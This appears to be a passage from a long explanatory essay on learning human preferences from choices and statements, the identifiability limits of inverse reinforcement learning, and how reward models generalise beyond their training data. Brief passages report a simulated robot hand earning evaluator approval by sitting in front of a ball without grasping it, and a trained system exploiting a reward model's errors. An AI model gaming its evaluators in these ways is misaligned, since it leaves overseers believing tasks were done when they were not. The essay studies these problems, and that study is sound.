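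Choices can still help forecast demand for a new option if it combines familiar features. In the early 1970s, before the BART railway opened around San Francisco, the economist Daniel McFadden and his team fitted a model to how local commuters already travelled. The model used the time and cost of a train journey to predict that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, and 6.2% did. This worked because commuters had already been trading time against money on buses and in cars. Their past journeys could not have shown how they would feel about a feature that no existing form of transport had.

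For such a feature, economists can combine surveys with purchases, a method that Xhakollari and colleagues list among the corrections for hypothetical bias. Economists use the random utility model and assume that people weigh features the same way in a survey as in a shop, but that their choices are noisier in one than in the other. Fitzgerald cites a review of 31 studies in which real stakes made behaviour less noisy in nearly every case. More noise makes choices depend less on the features, so all the weights estimated from the survey come out too small by the same factor.

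Suppose a carmaker is planning a battery that charges in two minutes. In purchase data, each extra £1,000 on the price lowers a car's utility by 0.4. In a survey, it lowers utility by only 0.2, and the weights of other existing features are also half as large as in the purchase data. The new battery has a weight of 0.6 in the survey. Doubling this to match the purchase data gives 1.2, so the battery adds the same utility as a £3,000 price cut.

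The carmaker can now predict how many buyers would choose the battery if it added £1,000 to the price of an otherwise identical car. The difference in utility is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so 69% of buyers would choose the car with the battery, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. With the survey data alone, the carmaker would have predicted 60%, based on a difference of 0.4. In practice, economists also use real market shares to set the overall level of demand, so that respondents' general readiness to say yes doesn't inflate the forecast.

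The assumption that one factor corrects every feature may be wrong. If people exaggerate how much they care about the battery because it sounds green, as Fitzgerald's argument suggests they might, its true weight is below 1.2. Purchase data can't reveal this error, because nobody has bought the battery yet.

The best recent test of forecasts of behavior based on surveys alone comes from health care. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that asked people to choose between hypothetical services, such as vaccinations and screening, and then checked what the same people did. Predictions from the surveys were correct for 89% of the people who took up a service, but only 52% of those who turned it down.

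Suppose a clinic offers 1,000 people a vaccine and 300 accept. At the pooled rates, the survey would have correctly predicted 267 of the 300 acceptances, but it would also have wrongly predicted that 336 of the other 700 people would accept. If the clinic had relied on the survey, it would have ordered 603 doses, about twice as many as it needed. The pooled figure for refusals is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 32% to 72%.

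These studies also tested fairly familiar services. Zhang and colleagues note that none of them checked whether people trade one feature against another in real life as they do in surveys, and a forecast about an unfamiliar service would depend on this. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstate their valuations no more for innovations than for established products, but this encouraging result has a similar limit. A researcher can charge real money only for a finished product, so every innovation in the data already existed.

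Which kind of data is better therefore depends on the new situation. Choices are better evidence when an option combines familiar features in a new way, because people have already given up time or money for those features. If the option has a feature nobody has encountered, statements are the only direct evidence. They are probably more reliable about whether people would welcome the feature than about how much people would give up for it.

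### What kind of evidence an annotator supplies

Developers train language models on comparisons in which an annotator picks the better of two answers. These choices are much closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones, because the annotator usually doesn't live with the result. For example, an annotator who compares two answers about whether a patient should stop taking a medicine won't suffer if the advice is wrong, and gets the same pay whichever answer they pick.

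Annotators' judgments are in one respect weaker evidence than an ordinary survey, because a survey asks people what they would want for themselves, while annotators often follow a developer's instructions to judge what would be good for an unknown user. Lambert draws a related distinction between asking "What do I want?" and "Is X better than Y?". He also notes that annotators' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, although the models treat each label as independent.

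How much of a response's consequences an annotator experiences depends on the task. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. People mostly just read a poem, so an annotator who enjoys one more has experienced nearly everything a user would. With medical, legal or financial advice, almost all the important consequences come after someone reads it. An annotator can judge whether such advice sounds clear and confident much more easily than whether it would have worked.

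The research on hypothetical bias suggests what to look for, but it doesn't measure the error in these labels. No annotator is overstating a price. The nearest equivalent would be a feature that people reward when they judge an answer but don't value when they have to use it. For example, an annotator may give credit for a long list of warnings that a patient would skip. Finding such features would require following users who acted on the answers, and comparing how things turned out with what annotators had preferred. (Language models have a gap of their own between the principles they endorse and the choices they make, as Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found, but that is a different matter from the gap in the human data.)

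Developers could instead learn from users' behaviour, such as how long they talk to a chatbot. This would capture choices that have consequences for users, but it would not show the reasons for those choices. A user may keep talking because the answers help, because they are flattering, or because the last one was wrong.

### Which is the better guide to a person's interests?

The main argument for relying on choices is that somebody who gives up money or an evening for something has a reason to consider whether it is worth it. People also discover what they like by trying it, and a survey taken beforehand would miss this. Relying on choices also makes it harder for a developer to overrule people on the grounds that they ought to want something better. A Twitter user who says that he dislikes political arguments, but reads them every day, may be embarrassed to enjoy them.

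Edelman and colleagues reply that a record of choices mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and contains nothing to tell them apart. Some economists have tried to fix this by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by working out what people would have chosen with full information. But somebody still has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and how much information is enough. Edelman and colleagues point out that these decisions depend on judgements about what is good for people, which the choices themselves don't supply.

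When people state their preferences, they can step back from the moment, consider their lives as a whole and give reasons. Those reasons are especially useful in a new situation. If the man with the unread novels says he wants to read more because he misses being absorbed in a story, that reason suggests he might also enjoy an audiobook. His viewing history wouldn't suggest this, and neither would a bare statement that he wants to read more novels.

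But what people say on reflection isn't always wise or generous. Milli and colleagues built a new feed for each participant from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected, may partly explain this result. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. So reflection may weaken some biases and leave others intact, and a developer who relies on statements still has to decide which ones to trust.

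Some choices avoid the main weaknesses of both kinds of evidence, because people make them when they are not being tempted and still bear the consequences. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's forward-looking side decides whether to visit the platform at all, so a decision to come back is better evidence of what the user wants than another ten minutes of scrolling. Deleting an account is better evidence still. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are leaving are often the heaviest users, so a system trained on time spent would have rated them among the most satisfied users until they left.

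## Can preferences be recovered from behaviour in principle?

Deleting an account is good evidence of what someone wants, unless they did it in anger. Learning preferences from behaviour therefore requires assumptions about when people act sensibly and when they make mistakes. Suppose an observer had a record of everything a person does and everything they would do in any other situation. Without such assumptions, even this record would not make the person's preferences identifiable, meaning that it would not determine them uniquely.

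### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even if people never made mistakes, their behaviour would fit more than one reward function. A function that gives every outcome zero reward fits anyone, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Other alternatives are harmless, such as one that doubles all of a person's rewards, which wouldn't change any of their decisions.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Ambiguity is harmless for some purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. They apply the test to several ways of changing a reward function, including potential shaping, which moves reward around in time:

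$$\text{new reward} = \text{old reward} + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the current state and *s′* the next one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. In effect, an agent receives a bonus on reaching each state and loses it on leaving, so no route gains an advantage over another. This leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, as long as the observer has the right discount factor.

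Another change matters as soon as the environment does. Suppose a commuter takes a shortcut that is jammed half the time, although she could take a main road that is worth 3 to her. Two reward functions explain this equally well:

| | Clear road | Jam | Shortcut with 50% jams | Shortcut with 10% jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hates jams | 10 | −2 | 4 | 8.8 |
| She enjoys jams (she listens to audiobooks) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |

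Then the council widens the shortcut, and jams become rare. If she hates jams, she should keep using it, but if she enjoys them, the main road is now better. We could infer only the shortcut's average value from her old journeys. Rewards for events that could not happen in the old environment are even less certain, because they can take any value without affecting her behaviour there.

More observation can solve this problem. The commuter's choices among roads with different odds of a jam would soon show how she feels about jams, but only if she chooses well by her own preferences.

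### A person as a planner and a reward function

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that people choose well. It describes a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents what the person wants, and the planner *p* turns *R* into behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, which gives the person's action in every state. A pair fits the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

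Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Take someone who always picks cake over salad. Three of the pairs that fit him correspond to three "degenerate" pairs in the paper:

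| | Reward function | Planner | Best help when the café runs out of cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | Cake 1, salad 0 | Picks whatever scores highest | Find cake elsewhere |
| Creature of habit | Cake 0, salad 0 | Picks cake regardless | Buy whatever is cheapest |
| Perfectly mistaken cake hater | Cake −1, salad 0 | Picks whatever scores lowest | Serve him the salad |

Watching what a person does when the cake runs out doesn't show whether he wants cake. If he walks to a bakery across town, he may love cake, be following a habit that includes the walk, or be making a mistake. All three explanations can predict everything he does. They differ only in what would be good for him, which a helper needs to know.

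The helper can't play safe either. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and she has to order for him. If she orders cake and he hates it as much as possible while loving salad, she costs him 2, the largest possible loss. Ordering salad carries the same risk in reverse. If she tosses a coin, her expected loss is 1 in either case, and she can't do better than that. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy, and for any policy π that a helper follows:

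$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

In words, some reward function makes the helper's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could make.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the endless theories that fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps that this preference doesn't help here, even though a man who gets everything exactly backwards seems a far-fetched idea. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair.

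1. Any pair that fits also contains the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer can turn that description into any of the three degenerate pairs with a few extra lines of code. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes hardly any code. So the correct pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
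4. A sensible account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove versions of the second and third steps for programming languages in which certain basic operations are short. However, there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so they call their claims about actual human behaviour "semi-formal". The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support by noting that people disagree about what is rational and that thousands of years of work on the subject have produced no simple procedure for separating goals from errors.

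The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the sensible account were as simple as the degenerate ones, its exact opposite would be equally simple, so favouring simpler accounts still wouldn't distinguish the two.

Looking inside a person's head might help reveal their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect her code to see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would need to know what each part of the code represents, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled with what they represent.

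### Assumptions about goals and errors

The observer needs a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's goal or error, and can't get this from observation alone. For example, assuming that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want would rule out the cake hater but not the creature of habit.

The usual assumption, shared by the Bradley–Terry model, is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random and make serious mistakes less often. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but a model with only random errors can't distinguish this from a wish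 to finish late. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. A system that attributes the student's behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasure might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

A person's mistakes can reveal their preferences if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they make. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would stay away from a hole whichever of two prizes they preferred. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the prize they prefer, so an observer can tell which one it is.

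People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, they can eventually identify the best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer values the others. If the viewer instead settles into noisy rationality, choosing better-liked kinds more often but not always, the observer can recover the other values from how often each kind is chosen. For example, if the viewer watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the observer can tell that comedies are the best substitute when there are no thrillers, which may not be clear if the viewer ends up watching only thrillers.

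### Learning the biases from data

A developer could try to learn the planner along with the reward function instead of assuming a particular bias. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six of the simulated people made no random errors. One of these was optimal, and the others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about the risk of slipping. Another six were the same simulated people with random errors added.

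A neural network played the part of the planner, and the team had to add assumptions to make it work. They assumed that each demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. They also either gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples, or trained it first to imitate an optimal planner and then let it adjust. The scores show how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over demonstrators:

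| Method | No random errors | Random errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network planner, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network planner, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network planner, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network planner, learned without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
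| Exact planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the demonstrators' biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. Their results support that conclusion only for demonstrators who make no random errors. When demonstrators made random errors, as real people do, the exact planner collected about half as much reward as the network that had learned from known rewards.

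The network without the near-optimal start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It predicted behaviour best, even though its inferred rewards were nearly worthless. When the team moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, against 64% for the network with the near-optimal start. The exact planner predicted only 26%, although its inferred rewards were worth 98% of the maximum for that demonstrator. These accuracies are hard to interpret because several moves are often equally good. But a developer who tested only the predictions would have chosen the network whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

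Nobody has 7,000 examples of real people's behaviour labelled with their true rewards. To create them, somebody would have to judge what the person wanted in each example, which would require another normative assumption.

### Modelling how people choose

A middle course is to take the biases from psychology and estimate their strength from the data. The model by De Peuter and colleagues works this way, and it agreed better with people's rankings of voting districts than rival models did. One bias it covers is that people choosing between hotels A and B become more likely to choose B when they are also offered a third hotel that is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A.

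The model explains this apparently unstable preference with a stable one. It assumes that people have only a rough sense of what each hotel is worth to them, and that they also compare the hotels feature by feature. If the second hotel beats the third on both price and reviews, people have a reason to think the second is a good option, but the comparison gives them no such reason for the first.

The model predicted better than plain Bradley–Terry on all four sets of real choices. On hypothetical cars, the rival model LCL had a slightly lower error (7,290 against 7,322), but the difference could be chance. To test the model against people's rankings, De Peuter and colleagues added constraints that built in prior knowledge, and they found that the choices alone were not enough to match the rankings.

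The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's objection by assuming that the third hotel affects how people perceive their options, not what they want. That is plausible for hotels, but some people may enjoy feeling that they got the better deal, and for them the shift in choice would be part of the preference.

### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

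Misjudging how noisy people are does no harm, because it only scales all the rewards by the same factor. But if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the method can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Suppose a woman counts next year's rewards at 0.90 of this year's, and she goes on holiday. She might get a reward of 5 from it, with nothing afterwards. Or she might get 905, followed by regret worth −1,000 next year, which counts as −900 now. The holiday is worth 5 to her in both cases, so her decision fits either one. A system that counts next year's rewards at 0.91 would still value the holiday at 5 in the first case, but would value it at −5 in the second and advise her not to go. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary by far more than this error of 0.01.

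The same problem arises if the observer is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which an agent sometimes slides off diagonally. Two reward functions that both favour moving right on this grid can favour opposite directions on a grid without sliding. People also act on their beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out that behaviour only partly reveals these beliefs, so there are limits even to predicting what an agent will do after its environment changes.

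These are worst cases. The holiday example needs two huge rewards that almost cancel, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions might make their results less negative. Their theorems show that the method comes with no guarantee, but they don't establish how large its errors usually are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets more encouraging results by assuming that the demonstrator's behaviour always fits some reward function close to the true one. This assumption covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, but not one whose biases change from one environment to the next.

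A wrong model is also hard to detect from the result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

### What evaluators believe they saw

People judging an AI system's behaviour can also be wrong about what it did. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball.

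*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. It describes behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". The true value of a piece of behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, but with the features the evaluator believes are present. Given those beliefs, a system can infer from the feedback how much the evaluator cares about each feature, then use this to calculate the value of what really happened.

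This can still leave the value of some features undetermined. Suppose evaluators always believe that a robot that grasps the ball also lifts it, and they score such videos at 10. Grasping might be worth 6 and lifting 4, or grasping might be worth all 10, so the scores don't determine what a grasp without a lift is worth. A score for one video in which an evaluator believes the robot grasps the ball but doesn't lift it would determine both values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every real combination of features can be built by adding, subtracting and scaling the combinations that evaluators believe they see.

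The proposal is still theoretical, and it depends on knowing what evaluators believe. An evaluator might approve of the video because she wants a grasp and thinks she saw one, or because she correctly saw a hand in front of a ball and likes that. As in the cake problem, the same behaviour fits different preferences, but here they depend on what we assume about her beliefs rather than her planner. Lang and Forré suggest building the model of beliefs from large pretrained models, whose internal features might translate into the evaluator's own.

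### What people say about each other's mistakes

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. A friend who says "you always order the cake and then complain about it" is relying on some of these assumptions.

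A language model could learn these assumptions from text such as advice columns, diaries and novels, in which people discuss regrets, bad habits and self-deception. A developer would then not have to list every human bias or measure its strength.

Using people's comments about their own mistakes doesn't escape the theorem, because speaking is behaviour too. It is logically possible that a man who says "I wish I hadn't eaten that" always says the opposite of what he thinks. His words help only if the system treats people's comments about mistakes as mostly sincere and mostly right. That is still a normative assumption, but it is far easier to accept than a detailed theory of human error.

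Deciding whose comments to trust is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A network trained on everyone's comments would learn some mixture of these views.

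Learning from such comments still counts as learning without explicit specification, because the developer specifies only what to treat as evidence of a mistake and the system learns the rest. Nobody has to write down that the man at the café is a creature of habit, or what to serve him when the cake runs out. But most writing about mistakes concerns familiar ones, such as overeating, overspending and missing deadlines. When a new technology arrives, people may not yet agree on what counts as misusing it, in which case the system has no shared judgement to learn from.

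## How does a reward model judge a case unlike its training data?

A reward model scores any text it receives, even text about a technology that people have not yet learned to judge. In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the network learns to predict large amounts of text and, in the process, to represent many of its features, such as subject, tone and length. Training on human comparisons then determines how much each feature affects the score. If two features always appeared together in the comparisons, the score of a text that has only one of them depends partly on pretraining.

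### Features and weights

A network represents a text internally as a list of numbers, often thousands long. Many features of the text seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so a weighted sum of the numbers can measure how strongly a feature is present. The small layer that turns a language model into a reward model computes such a sum. Training on comparisons changes the rest of the network too, but it uses a tiny fraction of the data that pretraining does. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies suggesting that this later training mostly draws out concepts the network already has.

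Suppose a reward model uses only two features, accuracy and length, and each is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Its score for an answer is:

$$r = w_{\text{accuracy}} \times \text{accuracy} + w_{\text{length}} \times \text{length}$$

In the comparisons it learns from, the accurate answer is always also the long one, and people choose it 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means a score difference of 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. They give different predictions when a short accurate answer meets a long inaccurate one:

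| Weights (accuracy, length) | Chance that the long accurate answer beats the short inaccurate one | Chance that the short accurate answer beats the long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

The model's final weights depend on the path training takes. In a simple case, both weights start at zero, and each comparison changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two answers. If the features are equally prominent, the weights grow together and end at (1, 1). Now suppose people make the same choices, but pretraining has made length three times as prominent, so that a long answer has a length value of 3. The weight on length grows three times as fast, and the model multiplies that weight by 3 when it scores a long answer. Length then contributes nine times as much as accuracy (1.8 points against 0.2),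 and the short accurate answer has only a 17% chance of winning.

### When more comparisons don't help

Real data are less extreme, because accurate answers are sometimes short. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied whether enough such data would remove the weight on a feature like length. They call a feature spurious if it tends to accompany good answers in the training data but doesn't determine how good they are. They prove that training generally leaves some weight on spurious features even with unlimited data, for models that work by weighted sums and as long as score differences stay small. This can happen because preferred answers have more of the spurious feature on average, or because answers that differ a lot in quality also tend to differ a lot in the spurious feature.

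If people chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and quality alone set the scores, the two effects would cancel out, and enough data would remove the spurious weight. Real choices probably don't fit the formula exactly.

The team's experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a shorter account of the same work, describes how the team tested a neural network on pairs that reversed the correlations in its training data. The network's accuracy was about 25%, well below guessing, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

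In another experiment, a small language model learned to recommend hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention centre determined which hotel was better. Details such as the street number and the size of the lobby were irrelevant, but in the training data they correlated almost perfectly with the hotels' quality. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when the team removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The model had evidently learned a good deal about what makes a hotel better, but it also relied on the irrelevant details.

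The team then added "ties", pairs of nearly equal hotels that differed in the irrelevant details, and picked the winners at random. The lower-scored hotel in such a pair wins half the time, so a one-point gap between the scores has an average penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for no gap. Training therefore shrinks the gap, mainly by putting less weight on the irrelevant details. With 30% ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64% to 87%, and accuracy on familiar cases stayed at 92%. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both options the same score, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) chose the most useful ties, such as those with the largest score gaps, and got similar benefits from fewer of them.

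Someone still has to recognise that two options are equally good. This is easy when they differ in a street number, but harder when they differ in length, because people sometimes want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on requests where annotators preferred the longer answer.

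Developers who try to remove a bias from a reward model can also introduce the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model did no better than chance at telling the two shorter answers apart, but usually scored the long correct answer above the wrong one. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and these models sometimes scored the short wrong answer above the long correct one.

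### An early test of large shifts

On the optimistic view, a network pretrained on millions of conversations already represents something close to "a good answer to this request". Training on comparisons then only has to select this concept, which will also apply to subjects the comparisons never covered. Sceptics object that pretraining also supplies many other concepts that happen to match good answers in the comparisons, and training may select one of those instead.

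Clymer and colleagues studied this in 2023, using language models that are now several generations old. They trained reward models on pairs of good and bad answers of one kind and tested them on pairs of another kind, building 69 of these distribution shifts. Some were large changes, such as from cooking to mathematics, from English to Spanish or from easy puzzles to hard ones. Others were meant to separate following instructions from things that usually go with it, such as being agreeable or sounding like a typical person. ChatGPT generated at least part of the material for most of the datasets, and a student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

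The results were strong even when the test cases differed greatly from the training data. After training on Python programming tasks, a model with 30 billion parameters picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. It also did well on programming problems in an altered version of Python. These results suggest, but don't establish, that the model had learned to judge whether an answer follows the instructions, whatever the subject.

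The other shifts were evidence against this. Some requests gave an instruction and mentioned a reward for ignoring it, such as $100 for writing in capitals after being told not to. The model often scored the disobedient answer higher. It also favoured accurate answers when the request was for inaccurate ones, and favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions.

Clymer and colleagues found a pattern in these failures by comparing the reward model with the original language model, before any training on good and bad answers. The original model picked whichever answer was more predictable as text. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model tended to do well where the original model did well (a correlation of 0.7). It agreed with the original model on 70% of the test pairs but picked the better answer on only 66%, so its choices matched the more predictable answer slightly more often than the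 one that better followed the instructions.

One explanation is that the model had learned a shortcut. There are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right, so good answers in the training data were usually the more predictable ones. But if this fully explained the result, the model should have relied on predictability most after training on data where the shortcut worked best, and that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest, on evidence they consider weak, that features common in pretraining text may stand out more, like the length feature with a value of 3 in the example above.

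They also compiled a benchmark of 15 hard shifts and tried several ways of training on it. The best method averages the network's internal states for good answers and for bad ones, then scores a new answer by how far its internal state lies in the direction from the bad average to the good one. It did about as well as chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. The team had picked shifts on which standard training did badly, so this result is little evidence of how often reward models fail in ordinary use. Still, several quite different methods failed to isolate the concept of following instructions.

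In 2023 tests of models with 3 billion to 30 billion adjustable numbers, the larger ones were more accurate on the large shifts but not, on average, on the shifts designed to separate features. The larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with those of the simple judge. The results therefore fit the optimistic view well when the subject changed, but poorly when an instruction called for something other than the usual kind of text. The weakness on instructions matters more if another system is trained to get high scores from the reward model, since that system may find and exploit the cases the reward model gets wrong.

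### Later reward models

Fein and colleagues tested much more recent reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark, and found that these models also confused good answers with features that good answers usually have. When the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. When two answers were both wrong, all five models tended to score the confident one above the hesitant one, although a person relying on the answer would be better off with a warning.

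They partly corrected this without new human comparisons. To find a direction for hesitancy, they subtracted the network's average internal state for plainly worded answers from its average for hesitant ones. They then removed that direction from the internal state before the network computed a score. After the correction, each model scored plain wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hesitant wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. This favours the optimistic view, because the networks already held useful information about when they were likely to be right, and a preference for confident wording had been hiding it. The same technique worked for length, but not well for flattery or for a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models.

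Another recent approach is to have the reward model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained such models on 74,000 comparisons about maths, code and safety. One model's average test accuracy rose from 74% to 86% in maths, from 63% to 74% in code and from 60% to 79% in safety. On ordinary chat, which the training didn't cover, it rose only from 59.4% to 61.0%. A more standard way of training on the same data left the model slightly worse at chat than before.

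Written reasoning seems to help more when a new case has a checkable answer. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two networks that estimate how well an attempt at a maths problem will turn out. One reasons in words and the other outputs a number directly. The reasoning network's errors were modestly smaller than the other network's on familiar problems, and less than half as large on harder competition problems. A network can work out by reasoning whether a proof is valid. It can also work out the consequences of a new outcome, as de Font-Reaulx's formula requires, but it still needs information on how much people care about each consequence.

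### What scale improves

The largest test of whether more data and bigger networks help comes from the developers of the Qwen language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote answers up or down. Their models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion adjustable numbers. The effect of scale depended on what a test measured:

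| Kind of test | Effect of more votes | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers | Steady improvement at every size | Improvement |
| Picking correct answers in maths, code and science | Consistent improvement only in the largest model | Large improvement |
| Matching open-ended judgements by people or by GPT-4 | No lasting improvement, and sometimes a decline | Little difference between 7 billion and 72 billion |

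One result strongly supports the optimistic view. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers from only the mathematics site of Stack Exchange. It predicted people's choices between general chatbot answers as well as a model trained on pairs from all of Stack Exchange (62.9% against 62.8%). The votes on mathematical answers evidently reflected preferences that also apply outside mathematics. But both figures are closer to guessing than to perfect prediction, so both models failed to capture much of what people wanted from a chatbot.

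*WorldPM* also shows how a network can gradually stop relying on length. Early in training, the model correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. As the number of votes grew, accuracy stayed roughly level where the longer answer had won and rose slowly where the shorter one had. Only pairs where the shorter answer won can separate quality from length, and they are less common, so learning from them takes a lot of data.

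This qualifies the result that more data of the same kind doesn't help. More data made the model rely less on length, but only because some voters had preferred short answers, and on average its predictions were still more closely tied to length than the voters' choices were. If two features went together in every training pair, even 15 million votes wouldn't help the model judge a new situation that separates them.

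Wang and colleagues think that differences over style partly explain why their models didn't improve on open-ended judgements. Their larger models were more neutral about length and formatting, while many of the people and AI systems that supplied the judgements still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. When the team controlled for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most of these tests. Even then, training on more votes didn't help, and the team suspects that Stack Exchange voters and the other judges disagree about more than style. People also differ in what they want, so no single ranking could match everyone's preferences.

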